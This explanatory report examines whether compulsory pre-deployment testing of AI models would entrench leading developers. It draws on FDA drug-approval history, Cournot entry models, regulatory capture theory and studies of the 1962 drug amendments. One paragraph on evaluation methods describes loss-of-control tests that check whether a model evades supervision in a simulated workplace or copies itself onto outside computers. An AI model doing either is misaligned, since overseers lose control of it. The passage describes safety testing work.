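# Does strict pre-deployment testing of AI entrench the leading developers? The evidence from drug regulation

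## The claim, and how drugs and AI models are tested before release

Pre-deployment testing checks an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases or uses it. In the United States, most such testing is voluntary. During 2026, some officials and developers proposed making it compulsory, often citing drug regulation as a precedent. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the test results and approved the drug. Rules of this kind are called approval regulation. Critics reply that drug approval has shielded large drug companies from competition, and that compulsory testing would do the same for the companies that now lead in AI.

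### The argument and the people who make it

Economists call a firm already established in a market an incumbent, and a firm trying to join it an entrant. Testing costs both money, and much of that is a fixed cost, which does not grow with sales. Suppose a set of tests costs $10 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with sales of $20 million. The cost is also sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it if the model fails the tests or finds no buyers.

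Testing also takes time. An incumbent can keep selling its current model while it waits for permission to sell the next, but an entrant with nothing on the market has to pay for staff and computing with investors' money until it gets permission. If the wait is long or hard to predict, investors may refuse to fund the entrant, and the rule will have kept out a competitor that nobody ever sees.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI companies and government authority to block training or release. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, replied, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry's leading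 firms shape to protect themselves, and thought it unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The point about time appears in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter essay responding to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council. Hassett had said that the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug", though the White House chief of staff soon softened the remark. The essay argues that large firms can hire lawyers and survive a delayed release, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. It adds that models often last only 10 to 15 months, so even a short review could use up a good part of a model's commercial life. To support the claim that drug approval has had this effect, the essay observes only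 that mainly large companies endure the process, and it gives no figures.

Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, directed the argument at Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), writing that "only deep-pocketed companies such as Anthropic" could afford independent testing. The article draws a comparison with generics, the copies of an approved drug that other firms may sell once patents and other exclusive rights allow. Makers of original drugs would profit if they could design an approval route too costly for any generic to complete. Miller suspects a self-interested motive, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A fixed cost burdens a small firm more than a large one, so a testing rule can do as much damage to competition whatever its proposer's motive.

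Some opponents of compulsory testing make a different case. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns of "delays, uncertainty, and compliance costs" and of political meddling in release decisions. In that account, compulsory testing hurts American developers in general and helps their foreign competitors. A rule could do all the harm Castro fears without helping the leading developers against their domestic challengers, if it slowed every American firm equally.

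On the other side, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful point at which a regulator can act, because a company that cannot sell until it complies has a strong incentive to do so. The institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It agrees with much of the critics' case, describing the FDA as "a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition between firms". The two sides disagree more about whether the gain in safety and information is worth the loss than about the facts of drug regulation.

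Amodei has rejected the step from regulation to capture as "an overly simplified picture of the world", noting that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a check on corporate power. He is not neutral, since he heads a company that would profit if the critics are right. A more useful reply is that the rule can be designed to exempt smaller companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Amodei has repeatedly advised lawmakers to spare those that do not work at the frontier. In June 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing only for models above a compute threshold, a set quantity of training computation. If lawmakers set the threshold high enough, the rule will not cover the small custom models that Sacks is worried about. The remaining dispute is about the firms just behind the leaders, which are large enough to be covered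 but may not be rich enough to comply easily.

### What would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment, a lasting advantage for incumbents, is a vague charge until someone ties it to things one can count. Four serve for both industries:

1. The number of entrants, meaning the firms that win approval for their first drug, or release their first advanced model, in a given year.
2. The leaders' share of sales, for instance the combined share of the four largest firms. A market in which a few firms account for most sales or innovations is concentrated.
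3. The origin of innovations. Researchers usually count drug innovation in new chemical entities, drugs whose active substance nobody has marketed before, and then ask whether a large or a small firm discovered each one.
4. The time that leaders stay ahead, which one can read from how many of the top firms in one year are still at the top some years later.

These measures can move in different directions. Small companies may discover drugs and sell them to large ones before the expensive trials begin, so that small firms originate much of the innovation while large firms keep the sales. A rule might also deter many entrants without changing the leaders' share, if those entrants would have stayed small anyway. Each measure also has to be compared with what it would have been without the rule. Training the most capable AI models costs so much that few firms would attempt it under any rules,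 so a concentrated market doesn't by itself show that testing entrenches the leaders.

### How a drug reaches the American market

American drug approval began with a mass poisoning. In 1937 a company sold sulfanilamide, an early treatment for infections, in a liquid containing a chemical used in antifreeze. By the FDA's count, the mixture killed 107 people, most of them children. No law had required the company to test it for safety.

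Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company with a new drug now had to file an application containing reports of its safety studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The company had to prove only that the drug was safe. The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless the government refused it or extended the review, which could last up to 180 days after filing. Clarke writes in *50 Years*, an FDA history, that drug makers routinely sent doctors new medicines to try out on patients.

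The next reform followed thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed for morning sickness and that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had judged the application incomplete, which kept the drug off the market until the danger came to light. In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson (2024) blame the resulting law for fewer drugs and less competition. They point out that the FDA could have refused thalidomide under the 1938 rules. Thalidomide was unsafe, whereas the new law's main addition was a requirement to prove efficacy, meaning that a drug works.

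The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* required applicants to supply "substantial evidence" that a new drug was effective, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. No company could sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing, and if it did neither, the drug now stayed off the market. The amendments also allowed the government to demand reports of animal tests before any trial in people, and told it to make researchers obtain patients' consent in most cases. An FDA list of the changes also includes a review of whether older drugs worked. Any comparison of the industry before and after 1962 therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

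Today, after finishing laboratory and animal studies, a company files an Investigational New Drug application with toxicity data, manufacturing information and trial plans. The FDA has 30 days to review it and can halt the trials, though it rarely does. Three phases of trials in people follow. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for each phase.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
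|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safe dose, short-term side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs of efficacy | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

Together, these rates mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. A company with a single candidate will most likely have nothing to sell, while a company with fifteen can expect about one success. This strengthens the entrenchment argument, because a large firm can spread the risk of failure as well as the cost. But regulation does not create all of that risk. Many candidates fail because they are ineffective or harm patients, and a firm would want to find that out even without a regulator.

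A company whose drug gets through clinical trials files a marketing application. From the 1960s, the FDA's standard was two successful large trials. In February 2026, the agency's leaders replaced it with one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can come from animal models or data on related drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The change is smaller than it sounds, because many recent drugs had already reached the market on one pivotal trial under a 1997 law, as BioPharma Dive noted. Reviewers may still ask questions about the data or require more studies, and the developer then decides whether to continue, according to Biotility's *drug development overview*. The developer can also appeal. Monitoring continues after approval because rare side effects may appear only once many people take the drug.

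### How evaluators test an AI model

AI models do not go through a comparable sequence of phases. Evaluation usually begins after training has produced a working model and before customers receive it. Testers give the model tasks and score what it does. Amodei's proposal covers four dangers, and each needs different tests. For cybersecurity, testers might check whether the model can find and exploit a hidden flaw in a piece of software. For biological weapons, they might judge whether its answers would help a novice get past the difficult steps. For loss of control, they might place it in a simulated workplace where it could evade supervision, and watch whether it does. Sam Altman, head of the developer OpenAI, suggested another loss-of-control test in Senate subcommittee testimony that the AI Now Institute reprints. It would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.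 For the fourth danger, automated research that speeds up the other three, testers can give the model the work of an AI engineer.

Developers run many such tests themselves. Outside testers include private firms, research groups and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. Under Amodei's proposal, either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects would run the compulsory tests. Other proposals call such a licensed private auditor an independent verification organization.

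An AI developer mainly gives testers access to its model. Castro describes CAISI's arrangements with leading firms as giving the government access to advanced systems for national security testing. Testers can usually work remotely while the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A developer may also supply its own test results and a version of the model with some safeguards off, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. A drug company, by contrast, runs its own trials, pays for them and submits the data. When outsiders test an AI model, the evaluator does part of this work, so the burden on a small developer depends heavily on who pays the evaluator.

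The tests also differ in legal force. Amodei describes the laws Anthropic backed in California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. VandeHei and Allen found in early December 2026 that eleven weeks of appeals from the leading developers had produced no new federal laws.

Even the compulsory scheme that Amodei wants would require less proof than drug law does. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas, but the developer would not have to show that the model was useful. This makes the scheme closer to the 1938 law than to the 1962 one. Hooper and Henderson attribute most of the delay in bringing drugs to market to proof of efficacy. If they are right, estimates based on drug history since 1962 will overstate the burden of a safety-only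 rule on AI developers. But such estimates could also understate it, because general-purpose models lack the stated use that a drug has, and the AI Now Institute doubts that anyone can list a general model's possible harms in advance. Without such a list, a demand for proof of safety could grow far beyond four areas.

### Evidence that bears on the claim

Compulsory testing of AI has almost no history, so much of the evidence has to come from medicine. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a testing rule favours large firms, but not how often those conditions hold or how large the effect is. Studies of the drug industry after 1962 record what happened to firms under an actual approval rule. Researchers have to separate the effects of the 1962 law's several parts from one another and from other changes in those years, including the caution that companies and doctors learned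 from thalidomide.

Natural experiments deal with part of that difficulty. When a rule changes for some products and not for others, researchers can compare the two groups and set aside trends that affect both. But most of these changes adjust an existing system, which may have different effects from introducing a new one. Comparisons of large and small drug firms today are more current, but they include only firms that applied for approval, so they miss companies that never found investors because of the cost of trials.

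Some evidence comes from AI itself, on what tests and delays cost a developer and how government reviews have gone. This evidence is about the industry in question, but it covers a short period. Much of it also comes from voluntary testing that has mostly involved the major developers, whereas the claim is about their challengers.

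## Economic theory: when a testing requirement favours large firms

A compulsory test adds to what a firm must spend before it can sell anything. Economists have a standard way to calculate how many firms a market can support when each must first pay such a cost, based on the work of the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Depending on what the test costs, it may drive out no firms or more than a third of them.

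### How many firms a market supports

Suppose that n firms sell the same product. The price falls as they sell more, following the line P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity. Each unit costs c to supply, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F to develop the product. In Cournot competition, a firm chooses its own quantity q while taking its rivals' quantities as given. Before fixed costs it makes q(a − c − bQ), which is largest when bq = a − c − bQ. The firms are identical, so Q is n times q, and each firm sells

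q = (a − c) / [b(n + 1)].

The price then exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying that margin by the quantity, writing S for (a − c)²/b, and subtracting the fixed cost gives

profit per firm = S/(n + 1)² − F.

S measures the size of the market. The square appears because an extra firm both takes sales from the others and pushes down the price. Firms keep entering until the next one would lose money, so the number of firms, n, is the largest whole number for which (n + 1)² is at most S/F.

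Take a market with S = 160, where developing a product costs F = 1.

| Case | S | F | Firms | Profit of each | Profit of each if one more entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 160 | 1 | 11 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Test adds 2% to F | 160 | 1.02 | 11 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Test doubles F | 160 | 2 | 7 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Two-month delay | 133.3 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

The 2% test drives no firm out, because all eleven earn enough profit to cover it. The eleventh firm would leave only if F rose by more than 11%. Doubling F would leave seven firms, raise the four largest firms' share of sales from 36% to 57%, and widen the gap between price and unit cost by half.

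The delay reduces S. If a product sells for twelve months before something better replaces it, a two-month wait removes a sixth of its sales, and S falls from 160 to 133.3. That is enough to remove one firm, as is any wait longer than about five weeks. A delay can therefore push out a firm even if the test is free, and it can do more damage than a test fee.

The number of firms the market can support depends only on the ratio of S to F. If a test doubles F and the market later doubles in size while the cost of the test stays the same, there is room for eleven firms again. A given test therefore tends to remove the largest share of firms in a small or young market, and market growth can make room for them again.

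These results depend little on the straight-line demand curve. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) uses a version in which customers spend the same total amount whatever the price. The number of firms is then the square root of S/F, rounded down, which gives one more firm in every row of the table.

### Firms that entered before the rule

The table compares markets in which every firm faces the same rule from the start. Real rules arrive after some firms have entered, and lawmakers often exempt firms or products already on the market (known as grandfathering). Suppose the market has only seven firms when the rule arrives, each of which paid F = 1. An eighth firm would reduce each firm's profit before fixed costs to 160/81, or 1.98. It would enter at F = 1 and make 0.98, but at F = 2 it would lose 0.02, so it stays out.

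The seven incumbents each keep a profit of 1.5, which would have fallen to 0.11 if the rule had not kept out four more firms. Nearly all of that profit now depends on the rule, so they have good reason to defend it, even if they opposed it at first. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, quotes a real case from the economist Kip Viscusi. Large American textile firms stopped pressing for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had met it. Viscusi presumed that the cost of compliance was keeping newcomers out.

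Incumbents can have this advantage even without a legal exemption. Suppose eleven firms have each spent 1 on a product when the government orders them to spend another 1 on testing. The first payment is sunk, so each firm compares the 1.11 it can still earn with the 1 it must pay for testing, and all eleven stay. The market shrinks to seven firms only when they need to replace their products and face the full cost of 2. A study that counted firms soon after the rule took effect would not detect this decline.

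There is some evidence that sunk costs keep firms from leaving a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* covers 31 chemical products, controlling for market size and the cost of entry. Products with a higher ratio of sunk to variable costs had more producers, which fits barriers to exit better than barriers to entry. But AI developers replace their models far more often than chemical companies replace their plants, so sunk costs would keep AI developers in the market for less time.

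### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all firms are identical, so it predicts how many survive but not which ones. It also can't show the same test costing a small firm half its revenue and a large firm a tenth of a percent. An entrant that expects fewer sales than the incumbents will drop out at a lower test cost than the table implies.

The model also assumes that every product passes. Suppose the test is free, but half of all finished products fail it and earn nothing. A firm will then enter only if it expects to make at least twice F when its product passes, which limits the market to seven firms, just as doubling F did. Investors may demand still more to bear the risk. In *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, Pindyck calculates a risk-adjusted sunk cost of entry and finds that it is far larger than the direct cost under reasonable assumptions.

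Two other simplifications in the model matter for AI. It treats F as a given sum that no firm can choose to raise, and it assumes that a test gives customers no information they want. If firms can raise F, the test can have almost no effect on concentration, or firms can use it against their rivals. If the test gives customers useful information, it can help entrants.

### Spending races and rivals' costs

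Leading AI developers choose how much to spend on training, and each spends more partly because the others do. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 1991) sets out a theory of industries like this. Where firms can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising, a larger market raises the reward for having the best product. Beyond a certain market size, firms respond to further growth by spending more, and the number of firms stops rising with the market. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton 1987) had already argued that some industries must stay concentrated however large the economy becomes.

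Ford and Stern work through an example from Sutton's equations. With their figures, the race to improve quality starts when the market has room for about three firms, and the number of firms then falls slowly as the market grows. Customers still gain, because quality rises faster than price. The basic cost of entry affects the number of firms only through its ratio to market size, so it matters less as the market grows. If AI is like this, a test with a moderate fixed cost would have little effect on the number of leading developers. It could still matter to a company that serves a small specialised market and never joined the race.

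The theory has empirical support across industries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that markets where firms escalate their sunk costs have a higher minimum concentration than markets where technology sets those costs, and that their minimum falls more slowly as the market grows.

A leading firm may also welcome a rule because it raises competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. A measure that raises the small firms' costs makes them sell less, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if its price rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if a rule let it charge $3 more per unit but raised its average cost by $1, it would make $2 more on each sale. The gain is larger when customers have few alternatives, and disappears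 if they would all leave at the slightest price rise.

Salop and Scheffman compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately and works even if no rival leaves. Their example closest to testing is a compulsory product standard, which may cost the dominant firm almost nothing while excluding others. In a later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), they show that smaller firms can sometimes profit too, if further entry is blocked and the price rises enough. A rule that hurts start-ups might therefore benefit second-tier AI developers as well as the leading ones.

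This argument fits testing imperfectly because it relies mainly on the cost of producing one more unit, and a test is a one-off expense that doesn't change the cost of serving another customer. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) prove that in many models of competition, including Cournot's, a firm can profit from a rise in everyone's fixed costs, even its own, if the rise is just enough to push out one competitor.

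In the free-entry example, eleven firms each make a profit of 0.11. If F rises from 1 to 1.11, the eleventh firm can no longer make a profit. If it leaves, the other ten make 0.21 each, almost twice as much as before, even though they also pay the higher cost. A leader whose fixed cost rose to 1.20 would still make slightly more than before.

A developer's willingness to bear the cost of a test is weak evidence that it is acting against its own interest. Hviid and Olczak warn regulators about this, and show that the excluded firm may be more efficient. But their result holds only if the firm that raises the cost is sure to stay in the market, which is more plausible for a rich incumbent than for one of eleven identical firms.

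### Politics and the regulator

These models show who would gain from a rule. Whether those who gain also bring the rule about is a political question. Stigler gave the best-known answer in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. Economists now call this the capture theory, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

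Stigler argued that an industry would seek rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the benefit for existing firms. The industry can get such limits because each firm gains a lot, while each voter loses too little to make studying the issue worthwhile. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

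The article notes that the agency regulating American airlines had not allowed one new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the first applicants for federal licences had filed 82,327 claims to grandfather rights by October 1936, against 1,696 new applications. The number of carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew greatly.

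Regulatory capture doesn't always favour the largest firms. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler argued that firms' political strength also affects regulatory decisions, which gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated industry. By that logic, a captured AI regulator might favour many start-ups over three or four leading developers.

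Stigler's general claim is also too strong. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited a book on capture and found, according to Wallach's review, that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to establish it. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, now interprets it less absolutely. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still harm competition, and drug approval is one of his examples.

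Carpenter goes further and shows that a regulator could favour older and larger firms without pressure from them and without charging a fee. In this model, a drug regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety. It updates its estimate of how dangerous a drug is as trial results come in. Approving a dangerous drug does damage that a later recall cannot repair, so approval is effectively irreversible. Waiting brings more information but annoys patients who want the drug.

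If the regulator knew exactly how dangerous a drug was, it would approve the drug whenever the danger was below a fixed level, which depends on how much the regulator gains by satisfying patients. While it is unsure, it approves only if its estimate of the danger is some way below that level, because another month of data might change its mind. As its uncertainty shrinks, it gains less by waiting and accepts estimates closer to the fixed level.

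A familiar firm benefits because a drug's danger depends partly on the care its maker takes, and the regulator learns about that care from the firm's earlier products. In Carpenter's model, the variance representing uncertainty about a firm starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 after four approvals, with no applications pending. The regulator then expects to learn less by waiting, so on average it approves the firm's next drug sooner. Up to a point, this holds even for a firm with a worse safety record than average, because a known moderate risk can be easier to accept than an unknown one.

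Early entrants to a market have a separate advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients stop lobbying for new drugs once they have one that works. If the first drug for a disease cures 60% of patients, an equally good second drug would cure only 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of the total. The regulator has less to gain by approving the second drug, so it takes longer. But a much better second drug can get a faster review than the first, for example if the first cures 10% of patients and the regulator expects the second to cure 90%.

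In Carpenter's model, a regulator that learns from evidence almost never approves anything immediately, so nearly every applicant faces some delay, which start-ups are least able to withstand.

The familiarity argument applies easily to AI. An agency that has tested ten models from one developer will know how that developer's safeguards usually fail and how far to trust its paperwork. Subsidising a newcomer's test would lower its costs but would not give it a track record. The argument about early entrants applies only if customers who have one good model stop pressing officials to release others. Because Carpenter's model takes the flow of applications as given, it can explain why a new applicant waits longer, but not how many firms never apply.

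### Approval as a certificate of quality

Besides burdening firms, a test can give buyers information they could not get themselves, which helps unknown firms most. George Akerlof described the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the market for used cars, where sellers know more than buyers.

Suppose half of all unknown AI developers sell a reliable model worth $100 a month to a business, and the rest sell a useless one. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. If reliable models cost $60 a month to supply, their developers will leave the market and only the useless models will remain. A trusted test would let those developers charge up to $100. An established company with a strong reputation can already charge nearly that much, so the test does little for it.

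Ariel Katz applied this reasoning to medicine in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007). Patients and doctors can rarely judge a new drug from their own experience, so approval works partly as a certificate that a drug is good. This benefits producers of good drugs as well as patients. A small company with a promising drug and no reputation could benefit most, since buyers and investors can rely on the regulator's judgment instead of the company's word.

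In the free-entry model, a useful certificate raises S. If the test adds 2% to F but customers' trust raises S by 8%, the market supports twelve firms, one more than without the rule. A 4% rise in what customers will pay above the unit cost would produce that increase in S. If the test doubles F, S has to grow by 80% to keep the original eleven firms. Certification can plausibly outweigh the cost of a cheap test, but would have to be extraordinarily valuable to do so for an expensive one.

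There are two reasons to doubt that AI testing would help entrants this much. First, the tests that lawmakers are considering cover dangers to the public, such as biological weapons, while customers mostly want to know whether a model does their work well. A pass might reassure a bank worried about security, but it wouldn't show that the model can read a balance sheet. Second, a start-up that expects a certificate to pay for itself can take the test voluntarily. Requiring the test helps entrants only if it makes the certificate more credible or removes bad products that were damaging trust in every newcomer.

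### What would tell the theories apart

Almost every theory here is consistent with large firms doing well under regulation, so researchers need more specific patterns to distinguish between them. If fixed costs explain the advantage, a new rule should keep out a larger share of firms in small markets, where S/F is lowest, than in large ones, and entry should recover when someone else pays for the test. If a spending race explains it, the industry should be about as concentrated in countries or periods without the rule, and paying for the tests should do little to increase entry. Researchers also have to consider timing, because sunk costs can delay the loss of firms until the next generation of products.

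If incumbents' profits rise after a rule takes effect, despite their own higher compliance costs, the rule has probably weakened their competition by raising rivals' costs. Higher profits don't show that incumbents captured the regulator, because incumbents could also gain from a rule they opposed. Evidence of capture has to come from how officials wrote and applied the rule, such as who drafted the exemptions and whether the agency treated similar applications differently.

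Carpenter proposes using review times to test whether familiarity or capture better explains why large firms get faster approvals. Large firms have also submitted more applications, so the test compares firms with the same number of earlier submissions. If the large firms' advantage shrinks or disappears in that comparison, familiarity is the better explanation, because capture predicts that the advantage would persist. Carpenter's account also predicts that the advantage of the first drug for a disease depends on how well patients are organised, whereas capture predicts that it depends on the manufacturers' political strength.

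If certification matters most, passing a test should raise sales and funding more for unknown firms than for famous ones. We would also expect to see unknown developers volunteering for credible tests before any law requires testing.

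## Studies of the drug industry after the 1962 law

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, after Congress passed the 1962 amendments. Economists soon disagreed about how much of this fall the law had caused. Whether the law entrenched large firms is a separate question, because a law could halve the number of new drugs without changing each firm's share of them.

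### Predicting drug introductions without the law

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman estimated the number of drugs that companies would have introduced without the 1962 law. He fitted a formula to data from before 1962 and extended it to later years.

The formula assumes that drug companies want a certain stock of different drugs on the market. The stock they want grows with the number of prescriptions people buy and with what people spend on doctors. Each year, companies close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have:

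new drugs in a year = a + bX + cP − kN.

Here X is the logarithm of prescriptions sold, P is the logarithm of spending on doctors, and N is the number of drugs companies had already developed by the start of the year. A drug then took about two years to develop, so Peltzman used values of X and P from around two years earlier. The data for 1948 to 1962 gave a k of 0.67, meaning companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the number of new drugs in those years, including a fall from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed.

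Peltzman then entered the actual post-1962 figures for prescriptions and doctors into the formula. It predicted a recovery to an average of 41 new drugs a year. The actual average was about 25 lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the law. As a check, he made a second prediction from differences among 42 groups of drugs in 1960–62. It predicted that introductions after 1962 would be 106% of their 1960–62 level, but they fell to 43%.

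One objection is that the decline began before the law. Beckman's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of a Government Investigation on Marketing Practices* (1968), found that product introductions were already falling and that the law had no visible effect on the trend up to 1967, though Beckman expected one later. The size of the decline also depends heavily on the starting point. The fall to 16.1 drugs a year is 61% from the 1951–62 average, but 40% from the low point of 27.

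Peltzman can answer that introductions had fallen before and recovered, and that his formula predicted another recovery. But this answer depends on the formula, which estimates four numbers from 15 years of data and leaves out how hard drugs are to discover. If the market grows at a steady rate, the formula predicts the same number of new drugs every year, even if drugs are getting harder to discover. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that anything missing from the formula that reduced innovation after 1962 is counted as an effect of the law.

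Peltzman went on to ask whether consumers were better off. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for a typical new drug should have dropped as they learned how well it worked, but it hardly dropped. He concluded that most of the missing drugs would have been worth their price, and put the lost benefit to consumers at $300 million to $400 million a year. Weaker price competition cost them about another $50 million. But the law also saved consumers $100 million to $150 million a year that they would have wasted on ineffective drugs, or less than half that if one allows for doctors learning to avoid such drugs anyway. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion a year Americans then spent on drugs. This calculation leaves out safety, which Peltzman covered in separate work.

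Peltzman's $50 million figure for price competition bears most directly on entrenchment, but the evidence for it is thin. From 1952 to 1962, drug prices tended to rise more slowly two years after a year with many new drugs. By that pattern, losing 20 new drugs a year should have added 2.5% a year to price growth after 1962, but price growth slowed. He based the figure on a comparison of 51 drug categories, which suggested an effect of only 0.1% a year and explained less than 4% of the variation in price changes.

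He also did not find that the industry had profited. He wrote that the law had not hurt drug producers, but that it was hard to explain as a "crypto-cartelizing device", a disguised way of limiting competition. That judgment concerns producers as a group, so large firms could have gained at the expense of small ones.

One of Peltzman's lesser results does support the fixed-cost theory, which predicts that a costly test will do the most damage in small markets. The average drug category that received an important new chemical entity accounted for 1.8% of all prescriptions just before the law and 3.5% afterwards, so companies had moved towards larger markets. Beckman heard the same from executives at eight drug companies, most of which had cut research on drugs with limited uses because of the cost of government requirements. The drug maker Upjohn supported Beckman's research, and the executives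 had reason to complain about the rules, but Peltzman's result comes from prescription data rather than executives' accounts.

### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues considered four explanations for the decline besides regulation. The missing drugs might have been unimportant. The discoveries of the 1950s might have used up the easy opportunities. Advances in safety science might have led companies to do more tests without a government order. And thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that this caution would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

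In *Research and Development Costs and Returns* (1972), Martin Baily had already tried to separate the effect of regulation from the exhaustion of research opportunities. According to Grabowski and colleagues, Baily divided the number of new drugs that American companies discovered and introduced from 1954 to 1969 by their research spending about five years earlier. His model allowed this ratio to depend on the 1962 law and on the number of drugs introduced in recent years, which he used as a proxy for used-up opportunities. Both appeared to affect the ratio, and the result implied that the law had made a new drug 3.8 times as expensive to develop.

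Grabowski and colleagues repeated the calculation with data up to 1974. The proxy for depleted research opportunities no longer explained anything, and the new coefficient on regulation implied that regulation had raised costs almost tenfold. Adding five years of data had more than doubled the estimate, so American data alone can't show how large the law's effect was.

They therefore turned to Britain. British companies could use the same scientific knowledge and new safety tests, and thalidomide had harmed British families directly. But British regulation remained lighter. Until 1963, companies only had to register a new drug. A committee then began to review safety before sale, much as the FDA had done before 1962, and Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. A decline in both countries would suggest a worldwide cause, while any extra decline in the United States would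 suggest that the American law was responsible for the difference.

The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. The last column is the American figure divided by the British one.

| Period | United States | United Kingdom | US figure as share of UK figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 | 57% |
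| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 | 23% |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 | 27% |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 48% |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The American fall was about twice as large, which suggests that something specific to the United States roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

Grabowski and colleagues reached a similar figure by regression. British productivity fell by about 15% a year in the 1960s, and they assumed that American productivity would have fallen at the same rate without the law. After they removed that trend, the logarithm of American productivity was still 0.85 lower after the law than before it, so each drug cost e^0.85, or 2.3, times as much. Other versions of the regression gave factors as low as 1.8. One of these versions measured regulation by the average length of an FDA review, which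 grew from 7 months before the law to 27 months by 1967. By these estimates, regulation caused more than a third of the total rise in the cost of a new drug, so worldwide causes may have mattered as much or more.

Britain also tightened its rules, which makes the estimate too low, because the method counts none of the British decline as an effect of regulation. British companies also developed drugs for sale in America, so the American law probably reduced their productivity as well. Grabowski and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in British productivity when the country's safety reviews began in 1963 and found none that was statistically significant. But they had only eleven years of data, and their best estimate was a drop of about 30%, so the reviews may still have had a sizeable effect.

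After Britain began to require proof of efficacy in 1971, its drug industry's productivity fell faster than America's, and the gap between the two countries narrowed. This is what one would expect if such rules raise costs, but it is not conclusive, because companies had begun developing many of the drugs introduced in 1970–74 before the British law took effect.

A more serious weakness is that the British data start in 1960, so the comparison covers only two years before the American law. Almost all of the extra American decline occurred between those two years and the next period. If 1960 and 1961 were unusually good years for American research, or unusually bad ones for British research, the estimate is too high.

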